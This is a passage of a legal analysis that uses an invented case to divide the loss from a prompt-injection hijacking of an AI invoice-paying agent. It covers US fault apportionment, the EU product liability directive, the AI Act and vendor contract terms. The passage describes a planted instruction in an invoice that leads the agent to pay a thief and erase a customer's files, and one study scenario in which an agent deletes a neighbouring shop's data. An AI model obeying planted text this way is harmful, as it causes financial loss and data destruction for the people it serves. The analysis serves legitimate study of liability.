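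Until its reforms of 1986 and 1987, Connecticut had joint and several liability without contribution, so M could have paid $90,000 for a tenth of the fault and recovered none of it. The Connecticut Supreme Court has explained that judges developed the doctrine of superseding cause partly to soften such results. The court has since abandoned the doctrine where the later act was merely careless, because a jury can now divide the fault. It kept the doctrine for crimes, because state law does not let a jury divide fault between a careless party and an intentional or reckless one.

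Other states mix the two systems. In Texas, a defendant generally pays only its own share unless that share is above 50 percent (Bittle 2023), so D, P and M would each pay separately. A Colorado law, in force from January 2027, divides fault between developers and deployers of automated decision systems, but only in discrimination cases.

### Whether the thief's share counts

The thief's 40 percent costs C $36,000 only if the jury may assign it to him. States disagree about that.

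Georgia lets juries assign part of the fault to the attacker. In *Couch v. Red Roof Inns, Inc* (2012), a hotel guest attacked by unknown criminals sued the hotel's owner for poor security. The state's statute requires juries to consider the "fault" of everyone who contributed, including people who are not in the lawsuit, and a majority of the Supreme Court of Georgia held that the ordinary meaning of "fault" includes intentional crimes. The guest objected that hotels would have less reason to protect people, and the court answered that they would still pay for their own share. Two justices dissented because Georgia's judges had traditionally refused to weigh carelessness against intentional wrongs, and they thought the legislature had not clearly changed this.

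Jurors do not always blame the criminal. A later Georgia jury put 95 percent of the fault for an assault on the pharmacy chain CVS, 5 percent on the victim and none on the attacker. BCLP's *Georgia Supreme Court Takes Aim at Premises Liability and Apportionment* reports that the state's highest court let the verdict stand because of how the trial judge had worded the instructions, but doubted that a jury could logically reach it. Georgia changed the law in 2025. A judge must now order a new trial in a negligent-security case if the jury does not give the criminal a reasonable share of the fault, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Georgia Tort Reform Laws Bring Significant Changes*. The law also presumes that most of the fault is the criminal's, according to Jones Day's *Georgia Enacts Major Tort Reform Legislation* (2025). The law covers property owners, occupiers and security contractors,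 so it probably would not apply to an AI agent. If a state made the same presumption for hijackings, C could usually expect less than $45,000 under several liability.

The dissent in the Red Roof case surveys other states' rules. Alaska, Michigan and Indiana define fault to include intentional acts, while Mississippi and Connecticut exclude them. Louisiana's highest court read its state's statute as broad enough to allow careless and intentional fault to be compared, but refused to compare a careless property owner's fault with a criminal's. Tennessee refuses the comparison when the crime is the risk that the defendant's carelessness created, which is close to the reasoning of section 449. More recently, Utah's highest court confirmed in *Graves v. North Eastern Services* that Utah juries may assign a share of fault for intentional wrongs.

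If the jury leaves the thief out, D's 30 points become half the total, P's 20 a third and M's 10 a sixth. The firms then pay what they would under joint and several liability with contribution. The two systems differ only when a firm cannot pay, as the table shows.

| Rule | D pays | P pays | M pays | C is left with a loss of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, thief counted | $27,000 | $18,000 | $9,000 | $36,000 |
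| Several liability, thief not counted | $45,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| Several liability, thief not counted, D bankrupt | $0 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Joint and several liability, after contribution | $45,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several liability, D bankrupt | $0 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

Assigning the thief a share of the fault can help a careless claimant. If a court let D sue in tort for its own $400,000 loss, D would be 30 percent at fault and could still recover $80,000 from P and $40,000 from M. If the court left the thief out, D's share would be 50 percent, and D would recover nothing in a state that bars claimants at 50 percent.

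Section 14 of the American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment, published in 2000, offers a compromise: a party that is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. D would then owe C up to $63,000, and with P's and M's shares C would be fully paid. McLane Middleton's *The Allocation of Fault Between Intentional and Negligent Tortfeasors* quotes the reason for this rule, which is that a jury tends to put most of the fault on the criminal, who often has no money, so the victim goes unpaid and the party that should have prevented the crime pays little.

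Section 14 fits D best, because D had promised to look after C's files, or at least had control of them. It fits M worst, because M never undertook to protect C from anyone. Some courts reject the section's approach. In *Pederson v. Barnes* (2006), a case about a lawyer's liability for the wrongdoing of an orphan's guardian, the Alaska Supreme Court applied pure several liability even though the claim rested on a duty to protect.

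Under the European Union's new product rules, by contrast, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defect.

### What mock jurors do with the AI's share

The invented shares leave out the agent, because software cannot be a defendant. Jurors may blame it anyway, and Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame. They recruited 199 Americans with university degrees through an online research service in 2026 and gave each of them two of four invented cases, each with a $100,000 loss:

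- A scammer plays a fan's fake recording of an influencer's voice to her husband, who believes she has been kidnapped and pays. The fan made several recordings, only one of them with generative AI, and nobody knows which one the scammer played.
- A man with kidney disease follows an AI diet plan, adds a fast that a friend recommended and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads an unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers.
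- A restaurant owner asks an AI agent to speed up a website, and it deletes a neighbouring shop's data from the server they share.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI itself. They divided it again after learning that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and a third time after learning how their percentages would turn into money. In the study, the company both made and ran the AI, so it combines the roles of model developer and platform, while the user's role is closer to the deployer's.

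About 36 percent of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. When they could no longer blame it, its share often did not go to the company. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. Much of this shift came from rescaling everyone's share, but in 26 of 95 answers the victim or user received more blame than rescaling would explain. One participant first gave the victim 10 percent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Without the AI, the victim had 25, the company 30 and the user 45, so the company that had made the AI received less blame than before.

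Learning how the rules affect compensation changed participants' answers little. Of the 258 answers from people who learned about a rule with a sharp threshold, such as joint and several liability, 10 crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. One participant cut a victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to allow compensation, but gave almost the same explanation as before. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could safely impose joint and several liability on careless deployers and users of generative AI. The evidence for this is modest because the sample was small, and for one of the rules the margin of error allows for a shift of nearly 15 percentage points towards the victim.

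The deleted-data case is the closest to C's. After the AI was excluded, the victim in that case still received an average of 41 percent of the blame, but that victim had managed the server and ignored two reminders to back it up. C did neither, though P's lawyer would ask whether C kept copies.

None of the four cases involved a planted instruction. The kidnapping case had a criminal whom the police never found, but participants could not assign him a share of the blame. The study therefore cannot show whether jurors in a hijacking case would move the AI's blame to the thief, a shift that would cost C money in a state like Georgia. Participants also worked alone, whereas real jurors deliberate before they settle on percentages.

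### Proving which part failed

The jury needs evidence about each firm to fill in these percentages, and C has to prove something different about each. Against D, it must show that the agent had more access than its job required and that tighter limits would have saved the files. Against P, it must show that a different design would have stopped the deletion. Against M, it must show that the model was defective or the warning inadequate, and that a better model or warning would probably have prevented the loss.

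The rule for dividing the loss affects how much of this C needs. Under joint and several liability, C can collect the whole loss on one well-proved claim. Under several liability, C loses whatever share the jury assigns to a firm against which C has no proof, so each defendant has a reason to blame someone who is absent. In Georgia, a defendant that wants the jury to consider an outsider's fault must give notice at least 120 days before trial. The notice need not name the outsider, so the hotel could blame unknown attackers.

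The table lists the records that would matter most in C's case. Which of them exist depends on the product and how long each firm keeps its logs.

| Record | Probable holder | What it would help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice and the email that carried it | D | That the instruction was planted, and when it arrived |
| The full text sent to the model | P, and M if it hosts the model | Whether the planted text reached the model, and whether P had marked it as untrusted |
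| The model's reply, including any tool call | P, and M if it hosts the model | That the model obeyed the thief |
| The model version and the checks running that day | M if it hosts the model, otherwise P | Whether a safer design was available |
| Permission settings and their history | P and D | Who gave the agent the power to delete, and who removed a safeguard |
| The tool's own log of deletions | The tool's maker, or D's storage provider | Which files the agent erased, and with whose credentials |

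C holds none of these records at first. In the Cline hijacking, for example, outsiders supplied the link between the planted title and the stolen token, and a claimant would need records to prove it. Once C sues, it can demand relevant documents from the defendants and, by subpoena, from firms it has not sued. But a firm may have deleted its logs on a routine schedule before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit, and it will usually face no penalty for that. C's lawyer should therefore write to D, P and M within days, asking them to keep everything.

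D's agent used one model and one platform, but the problem is harder when one company's agent passes work to others. Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a chain in which company X's agent hands a task to company Y's, which calls company Z's, and the harm comes from the combination. No person chose that combination, because the software selected the agents while it was running. The component-supplier rule rests on the assumption that somebody chose the parts, so it is unclear whether X counts as the final assembler. In most cases X has the best claim to be the assembler, since it built the software that chose the agents.

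California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy does not settle which of the three companies is at fault. Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every hand-off, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Technical standards for such records already exist, but no law requires companies to use them. Until a law does, a claimant may be able to prove that the chain as a whole caused the loss but not which link failed.

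In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not show whose pellet had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he was not responsible. If two agents had access to C's files and nobody can tell from the logs which one deleted them, C could ask for the same treatment. But C would first have to show that both suppliers were careless, and a supplier whose agent behaved properly would owe nothing, however poor the logs were.

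Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest putting the evidence in a graph of how people, firms and AI systems affected one another, and using an AI system's safeguards as evidence of how much care its makers took. The graph would help a jury follow what happened in D's case, where the thief's email, P's software, M's model and D's permissions each had an effect. It would not replace a missing log, and an expert who has to guess at a connection will be cross-examined on the guess.

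## The European Union's product liability rules

In Europe, C's chance of making M or P pay for the erased files would depend mainly on whether C is a company or a private person. From 9 December 2026, new European Union rules treat AI software as a product and make its manufacturer liable for some kinds of harm, even if the manufacturer was careful. Only private people can claim under these rules.

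The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets out its product liability rules and replaces a directive from 1985. The 27 member states must pass national laws to implement it, and on most points those laws can't be stricter or more lenient than the directive.

### When and where the new rules apply

The directive covers products that a business first supplies or uses in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the 1985 rules continued only for products from before that date, so neither set applied to products launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software.

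However, a substantial modification can turn an old agent into a new product. Under Articles 4 and 8, a change can count as substantial if the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee it and it raises the risk or creates a new one. Under the directive's preamble, this includes software updates, and the modified product is treated as new from the day of the change. If P launched an agent in 2025 that only read invoices, and a 2027 update let it pay them and delete files, the new rules would probably apply from that update. A routine patch would leave the agent under the old rules.

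EU member states are adopting the directive at different speeds. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished writing it into national law by August, according to Reed Smith's law-firm alert *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November that would take effect on 1 January 2027, three weeks after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Other states may have passed laws since August.

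The delay matters to victims because a directive binds states, not private firms. In a country that has not yet implemented the directive, C could not rely on it directly against P. The national court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allowed, and C might have a claim against the state for implementing the directive late.

### Who may claim, and for what

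Article 5 gives the right to compensation to "any natural person", which excludes companies. Article 6 limits the damage covered to death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

The directive covers property used for both private and professional purposes, but not data used for both. If a defective product destroys a laptop that someone uses at home and for work, the owner can claim for the laptop, but can claim for its data only if the data were purely private. According to the preamble, compensating for data with any professional use could bring too many lawsuits.

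The preamble also rules out claims based solely on purely financial loss or a breach of privacy. It distinguishes destroying data from leaking them, which it leaves to data-protection law. The rules therefore apply to the losses in the invented case as follows.

| Victim and loss | Claim under the directive | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| D, a company: $400,000 stolen | None | Contract with P; national tort law |
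| C as a company: $90,000 to restore files | None | Contract with D; national tort law |
| C as an individual: $90,000 to restore private files | Against P, and against M if its model was defective; against D only if D built the agent | Contract with D; national tort law |
| The 3,000 people: copied records | None for the leak itself | Data-protection law, mainly against D |

Even if D were a sole trader, and so a natural person, it would have no better claim, because the thief took money without damaging any property. D and C the company can still bring claims under national law, which the directive leaves in place, but that law varies by country. French law generally compensates financial loss caused by carelessness, while German law mostly protects listed interests such as health and property. Any of the 3,000 people might have a claim under the directive if the theft caused them a diagnosed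 psychological illness, which counts as personal injury, but ordinary worry about misuse would not be enough.

Now suppose C is an individual who keeps family photographs and letters with D. C can claim the cost of recovering them. If C had a free back-up, there would usually be no loss to compensate. C could claim for distress only where national law allows it. P might argue that the photographs were in professional use because D stored them as a business. That reading would exclude nearly every private file in commercial cloud storage, so a court would more likely ask how C used them.

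### Who counts as a manufacturer

Software is a product under Article 4 and, according to the preamble, this includes software that customers use over the internet. The preamble gives AI systems as an example and treats the firms that provide them as manufacturers. P could not argue, as it might in the United States, that it sells a service rather than a product because D never receives a copy.

M has slightly more room to argue that the directive does not cover its model, because a model without an interface or tools may not be a complete AI system. But the directive defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that is built into or connected with a product, including digital services that the product needs to work. A hosted model that P built into its agent fits that definition, whether a court calls the model software or a service.

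D's position is less obvious. Januschewsky's article for small businesses concludes that a firm using software only internally, such as a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, does not become a manufacturer. That is right for a firm that uses a finished tool. But Article 4 also defines as a manufacturer anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use", and first use in the course of business can count instead of a sale. If D's engineers built the accounts agent from a general toolkit, C could therefore argue that D is its manufacturer and is liable without proof of carelessness.

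Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker developed or supplied it outside any commercial activity. A firm that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in both. The exemption would protect volunteers who write a free agent program. It is less certain to protect a company that publishes a model's weights to attract customers to a paid service, because giving software away can still be a commercial activity.

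### When a weakness to planted text is a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The relevant expectations are those of the public at large, not of a particular customer. A court must consider the product's foreseeable use, the effect of other products connected to it and any cyber-security requirements relevant to safety. According to the preamble, a cyber-security weakness can itself make a product defective, and a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.

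C has a good argument against P on this test. Few people would expect software for paying invoices to erase a customer's family photographs because a stranger's invoice contained an instruction to do so. M can argue that the public is not entitled to expect a language model to be completely immune to hijacking when no developer can provide that. M can also cite Article 7(3), under which a better product on the market does not by itself prove a defect. C would need to show more than a lower failure rate in M's next model, although M would still find it hard to defend a model far behind its competitors at the time.

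Warnings protect suppliers less than they do in America. The court considers them as part of the product's presentation, but according to the preamble they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. M therefore has no separate defence that it warned P and reasonably relied on P to warn everyone else.

A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect is due to software under the manufacturer's control, or to the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. M controls a model it hosts, and P controls an agent it can update, so neither can rely on its product having been safe against the attacks known at launch. Neither is liable for the lack of an update that it supplied but the owner failed to install.

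M might invoke the defence in Article 11(1)(e), which protects a manufacturer if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Prompt injection does not fit this defence, because developers publish their own tests of the weakness, and the defence does not cover a discoverable defect merely because experts could not fix it. Finland's draft law omits the defence, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a survey by lawyers at Covington & Burling, updated in August 2026.

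### The model developer beside the platform

Under Article 8, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product if the component was integrated under that manufacturer's control and made the product defective. The manufacturer is also liable for damage the component causes. If M's model was the only faulty part, C could still sue P alone, and would not have to show that P had chosen or tested the model badly.

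P is not responsible for parts it did not authorise. Merely making a connection technically possible, or recommending some brands, does not count as consent. If D attached an unknown company's file connector to P's agent, and the planted text came through that connector, P would not be liable for the connector's defects. C could sue the connector's maker if the connector was itself a product. P could still be liable if its own software was unsafe when used with the kind of connector that customers were likely to add.

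M's best defence is Article 11(1)(f), under which the maker of a defective component is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design, or to instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. M would argue that P gave an invoice-paying agent the power to delete customers' files and fed it unfiltered mail. That argument is strong for the deletion, because narrower permissions would have saved C's files whatever the model did.

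C would answer that the defect came from both firms, because M's model followed the attacker's instructions. The article does not specify whether the product's design must be the only cause or just the main one. If it must be the only cause, M loses whenever a defect in its own model contributed. If it need only be the main cause, M has a real chance in C's case. No court has yet ruled on the point. Either way, M has the burden of proof and would need to know in some detail how P built the agent.

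Many model developers are outside the EU. C can still sue them, and under Article 8 the importer of the product or component is also liable, as is any representative in the EU whom the manufacturer has authorised in writing. If there is neither, C can claim from a firm that stores and dispatches the manufacturer's goods, though software seldom needs one. A distributor becomes liable if C asks it to name a responsible firm or its own supplier and it does not do so within a month.

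### One loss, several firms and a thief

Under Article 12, firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so C can collect the whole $90,000 from either M or P. Under Article 13, the thief's crime does not reduce that sum. The preamble gives the example of "a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability of a product", which describes a hijacking almost exactly. C's own carelessness can still reduce the award.

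If D only used the agent, D is also a third party. Proof that D gave the agent far too much access would not reduce what P owes C, though it could help P argue that the agent was not defective. The same is true if D switched off a safeguard, unless P should have foreseen that customers would do so.

Article 14 lets a firm that has paid C seek reimbursement from the other liable manufacturers under national law. With the shares of fault used earlier, P would end up bearing $60,000 and M $30,000. Those amounts would fall to $30,000 and $15,000 in a country whose law also let them recover D's share from D.

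Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer cannot recover compensation from the maker of a defective software component if that maker was a small enterprise when it launched the component and the manufacturer waived that right by contract. The EU defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, counting companies in the same group together. A two-person firm that sells a mailbox connector could qualify, but a leading model developer would be too large.

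Germany's and Slovakia's drafts left the rule out. Freeman and colleagues report that the German government thought it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such waivers. On that view, larger firms can also agree in advance which of them bears the loss.

These agreements do not affect C's claim, because Article 15 forbids contracts and national laws from limiting or excluding liability towards the injured person. A liability cap in M's terms can limit how much P recovers from M, but C can still collect the full $90,000 from M.

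### Evidence and presumptions

C still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once C has presented enough to make the claim plausible, Article 9 lets the court order P or M to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. C could ask for the text that reached the model, the model's reply and the log of deletions. According to the preamble, a defendant may also have to compile new documents from its records. Member states already differ on this, as Denmark's draft expressly allows such orders while Finland's limits courts to ordering how a party presents existing evidence.

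Someone C has not sued may hold a useful record. The invoice, for example, is in D's mailbox, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

Article 10 eases the burden of proof further through presumptions that the defendant can rebut. The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in foreseeable use. The preamble's example of a malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. C would argue that an accounts agent deleting family photographs is an equally obvious malfunction. P could reply that the software followed its input, but this is a weak defence against someone who did not provide that input.

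If that presumption fails, C can argue that technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove. If the court agrees and C shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, the court must presume them. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty and does not require a claimant to explain how the AI system works. M's published attack success rates would help C show that a defect was likely. M could rebut the presumption by running the same invoice through its model and showing that the model ignored the instruction.

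### The same case in the United States

For C as an individual, the European rules are clearly better. An American court might doubt that hosted software is a product or that deleted files are property, and in a state like Georgia C could lose the thief's share of the award. Under section 5 of the Restatement, C would also have to prove either that M's model was defective or that M had substantially participated in designing the agent. In Europe C must prove that the model was defective, with the help of the presumptions, and M must then prove any defence based on P's design. The American rules are more open to C as a company, because they apply regardless of whether the claimant is a human being or used the files for work. The two systems differ least for D, which has the largest loss. D probably has to rely on its contract with P in the United States, and the directive gives it no claim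 in Europe.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI safety, determines which firm is the "provider" of an AI system and gives that firm the main safety duties. It does not determine who compensates a victim, but the product liability directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The AI Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only pays invoices is not listed as high-risk.

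Article 25 of the AI Act makes another firm the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If D used its accounts agent to rank job applicants, D would become the provider. P would no longer be the provider of D's version, but would generally have to give D information and technical access unless P had clearly ruled out turning its agent into a high-risk system.

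The same article requires a provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its duties. It does not have to cover who pays for a loss, but it would be useful evidence of what M had told P about injection. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt.

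Whatever the agent does, developers of general-purpose models must also document their models' abilities and limits for firms that build on them. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies such a model usually becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. P only sends instructions to M's model, so it is far below that threshold. Even a firm that trained the model further on its own invoices would normally fall far below it, though the firm might still be liable under the directive if the modification made the model more dangerous.

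The AI Act can also help a victim prove a defect. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change a system's behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. If a hijacked recruitment agent did not meet that requirement, C could argue that it should be presumed defective because it broke a mandatory safety rule. This argument will mostly matter later, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. *European Digital Compliance* (2026), a quarterly review by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the revised timetable.

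### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped the victims whom the product rules leave out. It would have covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, on certain conditions, presumed that a firm's fault had caused an AI system's output. This would have made D's case easier to prove, but D would still have needed a national law that compensates financial loss to recover the $400,000.

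*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return or for a new liability act. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Her argument addresses preventing harm but not compensating victims, because regulators can fine a firm for breaking the Act's rules but the fine does not go to the people the firm harmed.

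## What the contracts say

D's best chance of recovering the stolen $400,000 is through its contract with P. A customer that pays $60,000 a year usually has to accept its supplier's standard terms. Real suppliers publish these terms, which are a good guide to what D would have signed.

Three kinds of clause matter most. A warranty is a promise about how the product will perform. A liability cap limits the damages that one party can recover from the other. An indemnity requires one party to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other.

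### Who answers for the agent's actions

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include a section on agents, including a feature called dots. Users decide an agent's access, authority and instructions, and are responsible for what it does. They must set limits, review its actions and provide the oversight the task requires. They are also responsible for the payments it makes on their behalf, and must monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider.

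A user whose agent paid a thief could argue that the payment was not made on the user's behalf. OpenAI would reply that the user chose to give the agent a payment method and is responsible for any action it takes. The wording supports either reading. Courts often interpret an unclear standard contract against the firm that wrote it, which would help the user. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of late November 2026, include a clause meant to prevent this, under which neither party counts as the drafter.

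Anthropic's business customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts and for deciding when a person should review the model's output before anyone uses it. They must also tell their own users to check factual statements in the output before relying on them. This duty to warn would help the model developer show that it relied on the platform to pass on warnings, but only warnings about factual errors. The clause does not require the platform to tell the deployer that text in an invoice can hijack the agent.

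Google Cloud defines AI agents as systems that perform tasks for the customer "in a supervised or autonomous manner". The customer alone is responsible for using, changing or ignoring Google's safety filters. Google also disclaims all liability for agents that it offers on separate terms, such as those made by other firms. In October 2026 it extended its list of forbidden uses to cover agents, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. One forbidden use is mining cryptocurrency without approval, a common reason criminals break into cloud accounts. A customer whose hijacked agent did this would have to argue that the hijacker was the one using it.

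Neither OpenAI's service terms nor Anthropic's commercial terms mention prompt injection. The closest provision is in the May 2025 text of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its contract for business customers, where OpenAI disclaims responsibility for third-party content and for "security failures" that such content causes. An invoice from a stranger is third-party content, so if one hijacked an agent, a model developer could cite a clause like this against a platform that complained.

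### The terms side by side

The table compares the terms of three model developers, three agent platforms and one consumer service. The Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Salesforce entries come from the general agreements those firms published in 2025, which cover much more than agents. A particular agent product may have additional terms, and large customers often negotiate their own.

| Supplier and date of terms | Responsible for the agent | Warranty of performance | Cap on liability and main exceptions | Vendor's indemnity | Customer's indemnity |
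|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business, May 2025 | Customer | Works as documented | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and unpaid fees | Intellectual property | Claims about its applications or content, or use in breach of the agreement |
| Anthropic, business, November 2026 | Customer | None | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | Intellectual property | Claims about its inputs, or forbidden uses |
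| Google Cloud, July 2026 | Customer, for safety filters | No promise of accurate output | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities, fraud and a few others | Intellectual property | Claims about its content, or forbidden uses |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Customer, for its use | Meets stated service levels | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities and a few others | Intellectual property | Claims that its use broke the law or harmed someone |
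| AWS, 2025 | Customer | None | 12 months' fees for the service concerned, except for indemnities | Intellectual property | Claims about its use of the services |
| Salesforce, 2025 | Customer, for its users and data | Works as documented | 12 months' fees for the service concerned | Intellectual property | Claims about its data, or unlawful use |
| OpenAI, consumers, 2026 | User | None | Effectively $100 | None | None from individuals |

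A later version of OpenAI's business terms, dated 1 January 2026, has the same 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas (2026). ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same three exceptions from that version.

The caps are so similar that D could not have avoided them by choosing a different supplier. The warranties differ more, and they determine whether D has a contract claim at all.

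### D has to show a broken promise

A cap limits what D can recover, but D recovers nothing unless P broke the contract or committed a wrong. Suppose P warrants, as OpenAI does, that its service will work as its documentation describes. If the documentation described a hold on payments above $10,000 and the hold failed, D has a good claim. If the documentation described an agent that pays invoices without supervision, P can argue that the agent worked as described and that the fault lay in the invoice.

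P would have an even harder time against M if M used Anthropic's terms. Anthropic promises only that it has the right to make the contract and that doing so breaks none of its own corporate rules. It supplies the service "as is" and expressly does not promise that the output is accurate or error-free. Even if P proved that M's model obeyed planted text ten times as often as rival models, P could not identify a promise that M had broken.

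D might point to P's advertising, such as a claim that its agent could not be hijacked. Standard terms usually make the written contract the whole agreement, so such claims are not part of it. D could still sue for misrepresentation if P knew the claim was false and D relied on it. Courts are less willing to let a contract protect a firm from its own fraud than from its own carelessness.

P could also argue that the $400,000 is a consequential loss, meaning one that follows from a breach through some further event, and most of these terms exclude such losses. P would say that the theft is a further event and that the direct loss is the value of the service D paid for. D would answer that sending money to the wrong account is the direct result of a payment agent's failure. D has the better argument, because moving money was the agent's purpose, but if a court or arbitrator disagreed, D might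 recover only some of its fees.

OpenAI makes an exception for breaches of its own security commitments. The customer can then claim indirect losses too, although the cap still applies. A hijacking would probably not qualify, because the attacker doesn't break into any system and the malicious text arrives through the customer's own mailbox.

### What D recovers

Even if D wins on all these points, a cap of one year's fees limits its recovery from P to $60,000, which is 15 percent of the stolen money. D bears the other $340,000 itself. If D also has to pay C $90,000 for the erased files, its losses rise to $490,000 but it still recovers at most $60,000, because the cap usually covers all claims together.

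The cap could be even lower, because both OpenAI and Anthropic count the fees the customer actually paid in the previous 12 months. If D had signed up three months before the theft and paid monthly, its cap would be $15,000.

Liability caps are lower for beta services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability for them at $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less. OpenAI accepts no liability for them under its May 2025 agreement. If P had built its payment tool on a feature that M labelled as beta, P could recover at most $1,000 from M under Anthropic's terms, however many of P's customers the thief robbed.

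D has no contract claim against M, and the economic-loss rule probably defeats its tort claim. M might also have a defence in P's contract with D. Anthropic's terms limit the liability of "each party, and its affiliates and licensors", and OpenAI's exclusion of indirect damages also protects licensors, meaning firms that let others use their technology. If P copied this wording, M could claim to be P's licensor and invoke the cap against D. Many American courts allow an outsider to a contract to enforce a clause that was clearly intended to benefit it. D could reply that M sells a service rather than licensing technology, or that "licensors" is too general a word to show clearly that the clause was meant to benefit M.

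Even a good claim may not produce a public ruling, because OpenAI and Anthropic both require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute. Anthropic's American customers must arbitrate in San Francisco and give up jury trials and class actions. If agent platforms also require arbitration, the next customer will not learn from D's case how the arbitrator read the clause on third-party content, unless somebody asks a court to confirm or overturn the award.

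### A higher cap

A larger customer might persuade P to accept a higher cap for security failures. With a cap of five years' fees, D could recover up to $300,000 of the $400,000. With a cap of $1 million, D could recover everything, including what it paid C, if it could prove a breach.

Raising P's cap from $60,000 to $400,000 would add at most $340,000 to what P has to pay after a theft like D's. If the chance of a hijacking is 1 in 200 each year, as assumed earlier, the expected cost to P is at most about $1,700 a year, a little under 3 percent of D's fees. P could charge D that much for the higher cap and both firms would be better off, because P knows more about its software and can do more to reduce the risk.

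That price assumes that hijackings hit customers independently, but a thief who finds text that beats P's filters can send it to every customer on the same day. If P had 1,000 customers like D and lost 100 of these cases at once, it would owe $6 million with the standard cap and $40 million with the higher one, compared with an income of $60 million a year from all its customers. P therefore has a legitimate reason to refuse the higher cap, or to insist on a single limit for each attack across all its customers, as is common in insurance.

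D might do better to negotiate for a specific promise instead of a higher cap. P could promise to block payments to new accounts until a person approves them, or to keep its logs for a year. Such a promise gives D something definite to prove and makes the theft less likely.

### A direct contract with M

Some platforms let customers use their own account with a model developer. Suppose D pays M $12,000 a year directly and connects the model to P's software. D then has a contract with M, with a separate liability cap. D could recover from M only if M had broken a promise in that contract, and then at most $12,000, or $72,000 from M and P together.

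In return, D would take on an indemnity. Under OpenAI's May 2025 text, a customer must cover liabilities and legal costs from third-party claims related to its "Customer Applications", and the cap does not apply to indemnities. If the accounts agent counts as D's application and C wins $90,000 from M, M could demand the whole amount from D, several times the $12,000 D might have gained.

Anthropic's indemnity is narrower. It covers claims related to the inputs that the customer or its users submit, and claims arising from forbidden uses. M could still argue that C's claim relates to an input, because the agent submitted the thief's invoice to the model. D would answer that the clause is about material that infringes someone's rights or that the customer had no permission to use. D's reading is sensible but not certain, because the clause applies to any claim "related to" the inputs.

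### How an indemnity moves the bill

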